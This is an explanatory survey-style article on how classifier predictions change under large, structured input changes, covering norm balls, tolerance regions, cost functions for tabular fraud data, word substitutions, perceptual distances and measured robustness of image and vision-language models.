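# How classifier predictions change under large, structured changes to the input

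## What is a structured change, and how does it differ from a small norm-bounded one?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label a photograph "cat" or "truck", identify a handwritten digit, or mark a loan application "approve" or "refuse". Its robustness is how well its predictions hold when the input changes. Researchers usually measure this by adding numerical noise too faint to matter to a person and checking whether the prediction stays the same. Structured changes can be much larger, but they must follow the meaning or organisation of the data. Examples include redrawing a stroke, rotating an object, swapping a word for a synonym, or raising an applicant's income and credit limit together. The researcher sets a limit on how much may change, called the budget, and looks for the other classes the classifier will predict within it.

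### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier takes its input as a list of numbers. A digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers, each between 0 (no ink) and 1 (full ink). The classifier computes a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score. The inputs that receive the same prediction make up that class's decision region, and a decision boundary is where two regions meet. Suppose a lender's classifier approves an application when income minus twice the debt, both in thousands of dollars, is at least 10. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 16 scores 8 and falls in the "refuse" region. Another $2,000 of income would bring the application to the boundary, where it would be approved.

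For image classifiers, the decision boundary turned out to run very close to ordinary images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would make a network predict a chosen wrong class. They called the altered images adversarial examples. One of their networks misclassified only 1.54% of MNIST test digits, but changes averaging 0.065 per pixel, which a person can hardly see, made it misclassify every digit in its training set. Larger random noise, at 0.1 per pixel, caused it no errors.

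Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the effect to many small changes adding up. In a linear classifier, the score is a weighted sum of the pixels. If each of n pixels shifts by a small amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the score rises by ε × n × m, where m is the average size of a weight. With 784 pixels and ε = 0.25, the score rises by 196m, whereas changing a single pixel from background to full ink moves it by about m. On a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s, this shift raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although no pixel moved by more than a quarter of its range.

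### Norm balls and what they leave out

A norm measures the size of a change as a single number. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three commonly used norms. Suppose the pixels of a three-pixel image change by 0.3, 0 and −0.4. L0, the number of changed features, is 2. L2, the Euclidean length, is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. L∞, the largest absolute change to any feature, is 0.4. A norm ball is the set of all inputs whose distance from the original, measured by a given norm, is at most a fixed radius. The changed image is in the L∞ ball of radius 0.4 but not in the one of radius 0.3.

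In practice the radii are small. *RobustBench* (2020) is a public benchmark that ranks image classifiers by robustness. One of its rankings uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an L∞ radius of 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to about 3% of its range. *VanillaBench* (2026) draws 98 models from this ranking. A second CIFAR-10 ranking uses a Euclidean radius of 0.5.

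All three norms compare two images pixel by pixel at fixed positions, so they don't measure what the pixels depict together. If a handwritten 1, drawn as an upright bar of full ink 20 pixels high and 3 wide, moves one pixel to the right, 20 pixels on the left change from ink to background and 20 on the right change from background to ink. Forty pixels have changed by their full range, but the digit is still a 1. By contrast, *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) presents a pair of MNIST images chosen to show how close two different numerals can be.

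| Change to a 28 × 28 digit | Pixels changed (L0) | Euclidean length (L2) | Largest change (L∞) | Same numeral? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from background to ink | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Every pixel shifts by 0.1 | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 | yes |
| Goodfellow's 7 gives way to a nearby 9 | 91 | 3.21 | 0.996 | no |
| The upright bar moves by one pixel | 40 | 6.3 | 1 | yes |

If a Euclidean ball around the original bar is wide enough to contain the shifted bar, a ball of the same radius around the 7 would also contain the 9. The largest change to any single pixel is nearly the same in both cases. Counting the changed pixels ranks the two cases correctly here, but only by luck, because a curved numeral has more edge than a bar and shifting it changes more pixels.

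Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that closeness in a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. To show that it is not necessary, they measured how much two CIFAR-10 photographs changed when other researchers slightly rotated and shifted them. In both, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values changed, and the Euclidean length of the change was at least 15.83, about thirty times the benchmark's radius.

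To show that closeness is not sufficient, they ran studies with 399 people. A member of the team edited 75 MNIST digits by hand, changing about 4.5% of the pixels on average, with the aim of misleading people as well as the classifier. Participants named 95% of the original digits correctly and 3% of the edited ones, and they were nearly as confident about the edited ones. With CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy fell from 93% to 57% at a Euclidean length of 6, and from 91% to 36% at a largest change of 0.1. The photograph results carry less weight than the digit result, because both radii are well above the benchmark's 0.5 and 8/255, and Sharif and colleagues grant that a tighter threshold might make closeness sufficient again. The digit edits, by contrast, were no bigger than those of published attacks. (The true class can change inside a norm ball, as Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019),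 in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, also found.)

### Tolerance regions and reachable classes

Length in a norm is only one way to price a change. Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026), in *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, give a definition that leaves the price open. Choose a cost function, which assigns a number to the step from the original input x to any other input x′, and choose a budget τ. The tolerance region is then

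T(x) = all x′ with cost(x′, x) ≤ τ.

If the cost is a norm, the tolerance region is a norm ball, but other costs give regions with very different shapes. Suppose the cost is the angle of rotation, and is infinite for any image that is not a rotated copy of x. With a budget of 30 degrees, the region contains only copies of x rotated by up to 30 degrees. These copies form a thin curve through the space of all images. Most of the curve lies far outside the usual norm balls, and almost none of the noisy images in those balls lie on it. A structured region is therefore not just a bigger norm ball, and a classifier may do well on one and badly on the other.

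A class is reachable from x if the classifier predicts it for at least one input in the tolerance region. Writing f for the classifier, the set of reachable classes is

R(x) = all classes j such that f(x′) = j for some x′ in T(x).

The class predicted for x itself always belongs to this set, because leaving x unchanged uses none of the budget. Increasing the budget can add classes to the set but never remove any.

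The lender's classifier shows that which classes are reachable depends on the cost function. Suppose that changing debt by a thousand dollars is three times as hard as changing income by the same amount, so that the cost is the size of the change in income plus three times the size of the change in debt, both in thousands. The lowest-cost way to gain approval is then to increase income by 2 thousand, at a cost of 2. With a budget of 1, "refuse" is the only reachable class. If the cost is instead the Euclidean length of the change, the lowest-cost way is to increase income by 0.4 thousand and reduce debt by 0.8 thousand. This costs about 0.89, so approval is reachable with the same budget of 1. Only the cost function has changed, so a claim that a class is reachable is hard to interpret without knowing the cost function and the budget.

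The set also gives more information than a pass or fail result. One handwritten 4 may have only 9 as a reachable alternative, while another may have all nine other digits. A test that checks only whether the prediction can change gives both the same result. Kuriabov and colleagues raise this as one of their objections to the usual measures of robustness.

### Three questions about any region

We can ask three questions about a region defined by a norm or any other measure of change: whether it contains a point that changes the predicted class, how likely a randomly drawn point is to change the class, and whether there is a proof that no point does.

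Researchers search for an allowed change to the input that changes the prediction. The norm-ball literature calls this search an attack. Finding one such change proves that one exists, but a failed search doesn't prove that none does, because a better search might succeed. A proof that none exists is called a certificate. Some certificates are exact, while others hold at a stated confidence. Randomized smoothing, for example, derives the second kind from how often the classifier predicts each class on many randomly perturbed copies of the input.

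A classifier can withstand almost all random changes of a given size even when a much smaller change exists that would flip its prediction. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proves that for linear classifiers the gap between random and worst-case changes grows in proportion to the square root of the number of features. The paper also reports measurements on a linear classifier that told 4s from 5s, with every image scaled to a Euclidean length of 1. A change aimed straight at the boundary needed an average length of only 0.08 to flip the prediction. Random changes had to reach a length of 0.97 before even one in a hundred flipped it, which is more than the average distance of 0.72 from a digit to the nearest image of the other numeral. The gap arises because the classifier adds up the effects of the shifts in each feature,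 as described earlier, and random shifts mostly cancel while chosen ones accumulate.

The standard summary over a whole test set is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right at every point of the allowed region. *RobustBench* notes that computing it exactly for norm balls is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which in practice rules out exact answers for large networks. Attacks give an upper bound, and certificates give a lower bound. Suppose a classifier gets 92 of 100 images right, an attack succeeds on 30 of those, and a certificate covers 45. Robust accuracy is then between 45% and 62%. The benchmark reports only the upper bound, on the ground that certificates often understate robustness by a wide margin.

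### How research settled on norm balls

The norm ball began as a convenience when Szegedy and colleagues (2013) needed a measure of small changes and used Euclidean length. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues gave a reason to use the largest change to any pixel (the L∞ norm) instead. Digital images commonly store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards differences below 1/255 of the range, and a classifier has no good reason to react to differences that small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then made the set of allowed changes an explicit part of training. Their method searches that set for the change to each image that most increases the network's loss, then trains the network on the changed image. It works in principle for any allowed set, but they chose the L∞ ball and left richer notions of similarity to later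 research. Their best MNIST network kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried.

The case for wider rules came early. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found the same norm-ball rules in well over fifty papers on defences, most of which appealed to security. They asked what real attackers do. Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally can crop the picture or add a wide border, because the viewers do not mind. A spammer composes a message from scratch. To cover such cases they described five degrees of freedom for an attacker:

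- changes that nobody can detect
- any change that preserves the content, so that a picture of a given person still clearly shows that person
- any input that looks genuine to an observer
- any input that carries a required content, such as a working piece of malware
- any input at all

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" reports no convincing real case in which an attacker's change to the input had to be undetectable, which is the setting closest to a small norm-bounded change.

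Gilmer and colleagues also tested the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, requiring only that the digit stay recognisable. They changed background pixels away from the ink by any amount, and accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing random lines across the digit also caused misclassification, typically after six tries. The network had been trained against changes of at most 0.3 per pixel, and these were far larger, so the findings don't contradict the original result. They do show that robustness inside a norm ball may carry over poorly to changes that a person would easily ignore.

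Gilmer and colleagues pointed to a practical reason the norm ball had lasted, which they called label propagation. If the ball is small enough, every point in it can be given the true class of the image at its centre, so nobody has to look at the altered images to score the classifier. Goodfellow, a co-author, had meant the norm ball as a toy problem whose solution might generalise, and he still thought such work useful as basic research.

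No better measure was readily available. Sharif and colleagues considered several alternatives, including structural similarity, an image-quality score with a maximum of 1 that tracks human judgement better than pixel differences do. But a photograph of a horse and its slightly rotated copy scored only 0.36, while two pictures of different animals scored 0.89.

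## How can a bounded region of meaningful changes be defined?

The rotated horse scored low on structural similarity because that measure compares two images and ignores how one was changed into the other. A tolerance region can instead use a cost function that measures the change itself, and there are six main ways to choose that function.

Learning theorists use the word "tolerance" in another sense. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2022) compares a learning algorithm's error under changes of radius r with the lowest error achievable under a slightly larger radius, (1 + γ)r. With r = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, the algorithm's error at 0.5 must be close to the best possible error at 0.55. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to regions of any shape, each widened by a distance γ.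 In both papers, tolerance loosens the standard for judging the algorithm and does not define which changes are meaningful.

### Named transformations

The simplest method is to name a transformation and limit its parameters. Writing t for the transformation and θ for its parameters, the region is

T(x) = all t(x, θ) with every parameter in θ inside its limits.

*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses a region of this kind for MNIST digits. A digit can be rotated by up to 45 degrees either way, scaled by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, and placed anywhere on a canvas of 42 by 42 pixels. At its original size, a digit fits on that canvas in 15 positions across and 15 down, which with the 91 whole-degree rotations gives 20,475 versions of one digit. The angle, the size and the two coordinates of its position completely describe each version, even though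 many versions are far from the original in any norm.

Dividing each parameter's change by its limit and taking the largest ratio combines the separate limits into one. If the limits are 45 degrees for rotation and 30% for enlargement, rotating a digit by 30 degrees gives a ratio of 30/45, or 0.67, and enlarging it by 24% gives 24/30, or 0.8. Doing both gives 0.8, which is within a combined limit of 1.

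Limits on a quantity such as rotation angle are easy to understand, but they are the same for every input. A 45-degree rotation barely changes a round 0 but makes a plus sign into a multiplication sign. The method also needs a formula for the change, and nobody has one for an unsteady hand or late-afternoon light in a room.

### Moves in the internal code of a generator

Where there is no formula, a model can learn the change from examples. An image generator turns a short list of numbers, its code, into an image, and similar codes usually give similar images. A ball of codes therefore corresponds to a region of images:

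T(x) = all g(z, x) with ‖z‖ ≤ τ.

Here g is the generator, z is the code and ‖z‖ is its length. The generator also receives the original x, so the code only needs to describe the change.

Wong and Kolter train such a generator on pairs of an original image and a changed version of it. One of their datasets has about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 kinds of lighting. The model, a conditional variational autoencoder, has three parts. An encoder takes both images in a pair and summarises the difference as a code. A decoder takes the original and the code and is trained to rebuild the changed image. A third network takes only the original and predicts where the codes for that image will tend to fall, giving a mean and a spread for each number in the code. Training penalises inaccurate rebuilding and codes that stray from the prediction. The region contains everything the decoder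 produces from the original and codes within a set distance of the predicted mean, measured in spreads.

Suppose a code has two numbers, each with a predicted mean of 0 and a spread of 2, and the encoder places a changed image at (6, 8). Dividing by the spread gives (3, 4), which has length 5, so the region includes that code only if the budget is at least 5. Wong and Kolter set the full budget to the largest such length in a set of pairs held out from training, because they prefer a region that is too large to one that omits real changes.

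The budget has no meaning outside the model. For twelve corruptions of CIFAR-10 photographs, including fog, motion blur and heavy JPEG compression, Wong and Kolter report results at budgets of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the codes. A budget of 3.9 therefore covers about half of the corrupted images, but a reader can't tell from it how foggy a photograph may become.

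A learned region may miss real changes or include images that match no real change. Wong and Kolter prove that a well-trained model limits the first kind of error, because the region will contain an image close to the real changed image. They have no such guarantee for the second. They also tested the method on the MNIST rotations, sizes and placements described above, where the correct region is known. On average, the nearest image found in the learned region differed from the real one by an error of 0.11, a random image from the region by 0.54, and the farthest one found by 1.03. The last figure does not by itself indicate a mistake, since a digit turned to the left should differ from the same digit turned to the right. But fog and lighting changes have no exact region to check against, so it is hard to tell proper variety from the generator's mistakes.

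Another version does without pairs. Swain, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *SPAT*, train an ordinary autoencoder, which compresses an image into a code and rebuilds the image from it. They then let each number in the code move by at most a fixed amount:

T(x) = all d(e(x) + δ) with no entry of δ larger than τ,

where e is the encoder, d the decoder and δ the change to the code. Since the decoder rebuilds images only approximately, the original photograph may not belong to its own region.

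More seriously, a move in the code can change the image's true class. If a digit now looks like a 9, the classifier is right to predict a 9. Swain and colleagues note that three of the four earlier studies of such moves did not address this problem. The fourth trained a separate autoencoder for every class, which requires a lot of training when there are many classes. Swain and colleagues instead use a code with one number per class and add a training penalty that pushes the classes apart. This makes a change of true class less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

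### Flipping named attributes

Swain and colleagues give the example of changing a person's hair from black to red. The edit alters a great many pixels by a large amount, and anyone can see it, but the person is the same. A region can consist entirely of edits like this. List m attributes that an image either has or lacks, and let the cost be the number that change:

T(x) = all edits of x that flip at most τ of the m attributes.

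For a portrait, the list might have ten attributes, including glasses, a hat, red hair and a smile. With a budget of two flips, there is one version with no flips, ten with one and 45 with two, or 56 in all. A person can look through all 56 portraits, whereas a norm ball contains far too many images to look through.

The count weights all flips equally, so adding a pair of glasses adds as much to the total as changing the apparent age. It also doesn't measure degree, so a faint smile and a broad grin are the same attribute. Someone must decide which attributes to list, and the decision depends on the task. If the classifier detects smiling, the list must exclude smiling because flipping it changes the true answer.

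The formula also assumes that the editing tool, often an image generator, changes one attribute and leaves the rest alone. If the generator makes a face look older whenever it adds glasses, the real change is larger than the budget suggests.

### Prices and rules for tables

Tables mix amounts, dates and categories, so even the idea of a small change is unclear. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, ask whether a fraud detector should regard a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone as imperceptible. The question has no good answer, but the switch does cost the fraudster something. They therefore give each feature its own price list and add up the prices:

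T(x) = all feasible x′ with c₁(x₁, x₁′) + … + cₙ(xₙ, xₙ′) ≤ τ,

where cᵢ is the price of changing feature i from its old value to its new one. "Feasible" means that the values are possible at all; a payment, for instance, can't be negative.

For a set of card transactions, Kireev and colleagues priced disguising the device type at $0.10 and changing the email domain at $0.20. A different type of payment card costs about $20, the going rate on darknet markets when they wrote. A fraudster with a budget of $1 can change both the device type and the email domain. A budget of $20 covers a different type of card but leaves nothing for other changes. Costs can also depend on direction, so that raising a value costs more than lowering it. A norm can't represent this because it gives a change and its reverse the same length.

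The budget can also vary between inputs. A fraudster has reason to buy a $20 card to gain $200, but not to gain $15. Kireev and colleagues model this by setting the budget to the expected gain minus the smallest profit the attacker will accept. A classifier can then be safe for small payments but unsafe for large ones.

They deliberately allow the true class to change. They reason that an affordable change that gets the attacker what they want is a threat, whatever the correct label is afterwards. The distinction rarely matters in card fraud, because a fraudulent payment is still fraud whichever phone it is made from. It matters more in lending, because an applicant who really does earn more may be a better risk.

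The prices are also the defender's estimates. If they are too low, the region is larger than necessary, but a classifier that is robust on it is still robust against the real attacker. If they are too high, the region leaves out changes the attacker can afford.

Adding up a separate price for each feature ignores links between features, and Kireev and colleagues avoided linked features for simplicity. The XA-L0 penalty of Kuriabov and colleagues accounts for links by penalizing changes less when related features change together. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) instead wrote the links as rules for five tasks, including detecting phishing addresses and traffic from hijacked computers. One rule is that the hostname in a web address can't be longer than the whole address. If an address has 40 characters, 25 of them in the hostname, changing its recorded total length to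 20 without shortening the hostname would describe an address that cannot exist. In the traffic data, 432 of the 756 features can change, subject to 360 rules.

Simonetto and colleagues count any change that breaks a rule as a failed attack. They still use a norm to limit the size of changes, with a maximum Euclidean length of 0.5, because nobody had tested the alternatives for tables against human judgement. For classifiers with standard training, robustness to a search that ignored the rules was unrelated to robustness to one that obeyed them.

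*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) shows how a search without rules can go wrong. HopSkipJumpAttack, which was designed for images, left one categorical feature with roughly 800 entries in every category, a sign of invalid data. A version of the method with rules produced valid rows.

Researchers apply such rules unevenly. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning via a Systematic Literature Review* (2025) examined 53 studies. The attacks left unchangeable features alone in 33 studies, kept to valid types and ranges in 38, and preserved links between features in 28. Only 13 studies did all three, and only 6 considered whether the row kept its meaning. Using a generative model does not easily solve the problem, since the review cites a finding that up to 99% of the rows such models produce break the rules.

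### Word substitutions in text

Text has no equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel, because the smallest change replaces a whole character or word. The usual region gives each word a list of permitted substitutes and limits how many words may change:

T(x) = all texts that replace at most τ words of x, each with a word from its own list.

Suppose four words in a ten-word film review have five substitutes each. With a budget of two replacements, the region contains 171 texts: the original, 4 × 5 = 20 texts with one replacement, and 6 × 25 = 150 with two, since there are six ways to choose two of the four words. If all four words may change, the region contains 6⁴ = 1,296 texts, because each word has six options, including the original. Each additional word that can change multiplies the total, and for a long document no computer could try every text.

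Wong and Kolter include word substitutions among the structured regions that have an exact mathematical definition, but the definition is only as good as the lists of allowed substitutes. A thesaurus ignores context. It may list "fine" as a synonym of "good", but "the acting was fine" is much fainter praise than "the acting was good". Lists can also come from word embeddings, which represent each word by numbers based on the words that appear near it. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences, so their embeddings can be close, and someone has to filter such pairs out.

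Substitution also preserves the sentence's word order and approximate length, so the region leaves out many paraphrases that a reader would accept, such as changing "the plot bored me" to "I was bored by the plot".

### Perceptual distances

For images, one can also try to measure how different two pictures look to a person and use that as the cost:

T(x) = all x′ with s(x, x′) ≤ τ,

where s is a perceptual distance. LPIPS, the measure that Swain and colleagues use, feeds both images to a trained neural network and compares the activity in its internal layers. DreamSim, a newer measure, is also a neural network, fine-tuned on people's judgements of which images look alike. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, set a DreamSim threshold of 0.25 for photographs from ImageNet, a large collection in a thousand classes.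 This was about half the average distance between two photographs of different classes.

A threshold of 0.25 has no everyday meaning, and Swain and colleagues note that the right value may vary between images. The measures are also neural networks, so they have their own adversarial examples. An attacker might find an image that looks quite different from the original to a person but has a small measured distance from it.

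Even a perfect measure of visual similarity would not determine whether two images belong to the same class. The red-haired portrait looks different from the original but shows the same person, while a 4 and a 9 are different digits that may differ by only one short stroke.

### Projected Displacement

Muthukumar and colleagues therefore leave appearance aside and use labelled training data to find out which changes endanger the true class. Other methods also take a region's shape from data, for example by fitting an ellipsoid to an input's neighbours. Their measure, Projected Displacement, scores a change by how far it goes towards examples of other classes. For an image x and a change δ, the calculation runs as follows:

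1. From every class other than that of x, take 50 training images that represent the class well. With a thousand classes this gives 49,950 images.
2. For each of these images, x̃, find the direction u that leads straight from x to x̃. Muthukumar and colleagues call it an unsafe direction, because a long enough step along it changes the true class.
3. Measure how far δ moves along u. If it moves the other way, count zero.
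4. Divide the result by half the distance from x to x̃.
5. Take the largest value over all the directions.

As a formula, the score is

PD(x, δ) = the largest value, over all x̃, of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / (½ ‖x̃ − x‖),

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance that δ covers along u. The region contains every image whose score is at most τ, and the usual budget is 1.

An example with two features shows how this score differs from a norm. The original is at (0, 0), one image of another class is at (10, 0), and a second is at (0, 4). Half the distances from the original to these images are 5 and 2. The change (3, 1) scores 3/5 = 0.6 in the first direction and 1/2 = 0.5 in the second, so its score is the larger value, 0.6. The change (1, 3) scores 0.2 and 1.5, so its score is 1.5. The change (−3, −1) leads away from both images and scores 0. All three changes have the same Euclidean length, about 3.16, but only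 (1, 3) exceeds a budget of 1.

With a budget of 1, the region consists of all images that are at least as close to the original x, in Euclidean distance, as to any of the 49,950 representatives. This is because a change covers less than half the distance towards a representative x̃ exactly when the changed image is still closer to x than to x̃. The region has flat sides, which makes it easy to move an image outside it to the nearest point inside. Regions based on DreamSim have no such simple shape.

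In an idealised version of the measure, the score divides by the distance to the true boundary between the classes, which is assumed to be known. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that every change of true class then scores above 1, so a budget of 1 excludes all such changes. The practical version loses this guarantee because it uses half the distance to a training image, which is only a guess at the distance to the boundary. A change that leads away from all the representatives scores 0 however large it is, even if it produces a member of another class that resembles none of them.

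To test the measure on ImageNet, Muthukumar and colleagues applied each of 30 kinds of corruption, at five levels of severity, to 5,000 photographs. The corruptions included noise, blur, compression, snow and objects covering part of the picture. They treated every corruption as safe, meaning that it does not change the true class. For unsafe changes, they replaced one photograph with another from a different class.

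Many of the safe corruptions had a largest pixel change as big as that of the unsafe changes, so no threshold on this measure could separate the two groups. Projected Displacement and DreamSim each had a threshold that admitted most of the safe corruptions and excluded the unsafe changes. The safe corruptions that were excluded were mainly severe weather and digital effects, which scored high on both measures. These effects remove most of the detail from a photograph, so their high scores seem reasonable.

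Individual images can depart from this pattern. The following scores are for one photograph of a rose hip, in which the largest pixel change is 240/255 every time:

| Change to the photograph | Projected Displacement | True class survives? | Inside a budget of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour saturation | 0.38 | yes | yes |
| Gaussian noise | 0.82 | yes | yes |
| Motion blur | 1.30 | yes | no |
| Change to an image of another class | 3.16 | no | no |

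The motion blur is harmless but falls outside the region. The main results are averages over 5,000 photographs, which can hide many such cases.

The unsafe changes were also easy to detect. Replacing x with one of its own representatives scores at least 2 by construction, and replacing it with a photograph of another class is likely to score highly too. Small edits that change the true class, like those Sharif and colleagues made by hand to MNIST digits, would be a harder test. A digit edited this way may well be closer to the original than to any training image of another class, and would then count as safe.

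When an outline of the main object is available, a variant of the measure can refine the score by counting only the pixels inside the outline. This lowered the score from 1.4 to 0 for a photograph with a corrupted background, and raised it from 0.68 to 1.78 for another in which the corruption covered the object.

Muthukumar and colleagues also tested six ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench, first in an L∞ ball of radius 16/255 and then in the part of the ball with a low Projected Displacement score. Robust accuracy can't fall when points are removed from a region, and it rose for all six classifiers, from 25% to 32% for the best one. The change in ranking is more informative. XCiT-L12 came last in the full ball with 4%, but reached 17% in the smaller region and overtook one of the others.

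### The six kinds of region compared

When people specify the structure by hand, the budget is usually in units they understand, such as degrees, dollars or words. Regions learned from data can cover changes that nobody knows how to specify, but their budgets are numbers without such units. In practice, none of the six ensures that the true class stays the same.

| Kind of region | Who or what chooses the structure | Does the budget have units a person understands? | Is the true class likely to survive? |
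|---|---|---|---|
| Named transformations | The researcher, who picks the transformations and their limits | Yes: degrees, pixels, percentages | Usually, if the limits suit the class |
| Moves in a generator's code | The training images or pairs, through the generator | No | Uncertain, since a move can cross into another class |
| Attribute flips | Whoever draws up the list of attributes | Yes: number of flips | Yes, unless an attribute on the list defines the class or the editing tool changes more than it should |
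| Prices and rules for tables | Someone who knows the field and sets the prices and rules | Yes if the cost is in money, no if it is a norm | Depends on the task; Kireev and colleagues do not require it |
| Word substitutions | Whoever compiles the lists of substitutes | Yes: number of words | Often, but context can defeat a synonym |
| Perceptual distances and Projected Displacement | Human judgements of similarity, or labelled training images | No, though a Projected Displacement of 1 has a geometric meaning | Likely for common corruptions, unproven for small edits aimed at the true class |

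## How do classifiers behave when the changes are large and structured?

Classifiers are often far less accurate on the worst structured change found than on random structured changes, at least for images and text, where researchers have measured both. Fawzi and colleagues proved that this gap between random and worst-case changes also exists for linear classifiers under numerical noise.

### Rotated and shifted images

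Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested image classifiers on rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, combined with shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width and height (3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 24 for ImageNet). They tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal positions and five vertical positions, for a total of 775 versions of each image. Worst-case accuracy is the share of images that the classifier got right in all 775 versions.

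| Dataset | Unchanged images | One random change | Worst of 775 changes | Worst of 775, after training on random changes | Worst of 775, after training on the worst of ten changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% | 95.8% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% | 58.9% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% | 32.9% | 52.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the classifier was right about three times in five after a random change, but almost every image had some change that made the classifier fail. The errors were concentrated in some images. If each image had the same 39% chance of failing on every try, fewer than 1% would be classified correctly on all ten random tries, but 20% were. Rotation reduced accuracy more than shifting did. The worst rotation alone reduced it to 24.7%, and the worst shift alone to 66.2%.

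Rotating or shifting a picture pushes part of it out of the frame, but this missing content can't explain most of the classifier's errors. When Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view, worst-case accuracy was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

Measured worst-case accuracy depends heavily on the strength of the search. On CIFAR-10, trying all 775 versions of each image left accuracy at 2.8%, while a search that followed the gradient, adjusting the angle and position step by step in whichever direction most increased the network's loss, left it at 62.7%. Anyone relying on the gradient search would have concluded that the classifier did as well at its worst as on average.

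Training on rotated and shifted images recovered most of the lost accuracy on MNIST and much of it on CIFAR-10, but it barely helped on ImageNet. A stricter method, which draws ten random versions of each training image and trains on the one with the highest loss, raised worst-case ImageNet accuracy to 52.8% without reducing accuracy on unchanged photographs. Also taking a vote over several random versions at prediction time brought the best figures to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) compared training on worst-case transformations with specialised networks designed to be insensitive to rotation or shifts, and found that the training was enough to improve both accuracy on unchanged images and worst-case accuracy.

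Engstrom and colleagues report how often the prediction was wrong but not which classes replaced the right one, so the reachable classes remain unknown.

### Viewpoints and vision-language models

Rotating a flat picture keeps the same side of the object in view, but moving the camera changes what is visible and can hide what a classifier needs. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) measured how unstable the internal descriptions of a scene were at different viewpoints in nine foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data for use in many tasks. The models included CLIP, which matches images with text, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone.

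Accidental viewpoints differ from uncommon ones. A painting seen edge-on is an accidental view, because its structure has disappeared and no classifier could recover it. A cushion seen from an odd angle is an uncommon view that a person would still recognise, so instability there is a better sign of a weakness in the model. However, the scores concern internal features, which can shift without changing the predicted class.

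Newer vision-language models answer questions about pictures in words, so they can classify a picture when asked what it shows. *RotBench* (2025) gave such models pictures turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and asked for the rotation. All the models consistently recognised when a picture was upright, and the stronger ones recognised when it was upside down, but none could reliably tell 90 degrees from 270. This is a gap in their vision, but it doesn't show that they misclassify sideways objects, because a model that ignored orientation completely would fail the test and might still name every object correctly.

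Describing rotated pictures is closer to classification. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) tested Gemma-3, an open vision-language model, on a fixed set of rotations. It checked whether the model described a person's identity, their demographic group and the scene the same way after rotation, and flagged severe errors separately. Rotation made the descriptions inconsistent. The paper reports that fine-tuning on rotated images corrected the failures completely, which resembles the MNIST result above more than the ImageNet one. Training on these rotations may not help with other changes, such as a new camera position.

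Changes in camera position still make predictions worse. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested how well vision-language models could judge a task's progress by comparing a picture with a demonstration. Most did substantially worse when the two came from different viewpoints, and the decline was largest for small and medium-sized models. Step-by-step reasoning improved strong models such as GPT-5 only modestly across viewpoints, and often made them less accurate when the viewpoint stayed the same.

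The old weakness therefore persists in some form, although it seems to have changed. Current models handle upright pictures well and have most difficulty with sideways pictures and unfamiliar viewpoints. It is harder to tell how much the weakness has shrunk, because these three tests of vision-language models measure how well the models name rotations, keep descriptions consistent and judge progress. None of the results can be compared with the older classifiers' worst scores of 2.8% and 31.4%.

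### Edits made through an image generator

Editing an image through a generator can change its colour, shape and texture together. Swain and colleagues tried this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. They connected an autoencoder's decoder to the classifier and treated the pair as a single classifier whose input was the code. Ordinary attacks could then alter the code instead of the pixels. These attacks succeeded about as often as their pixel versions and produced images closer to the originals in perceptual distance.

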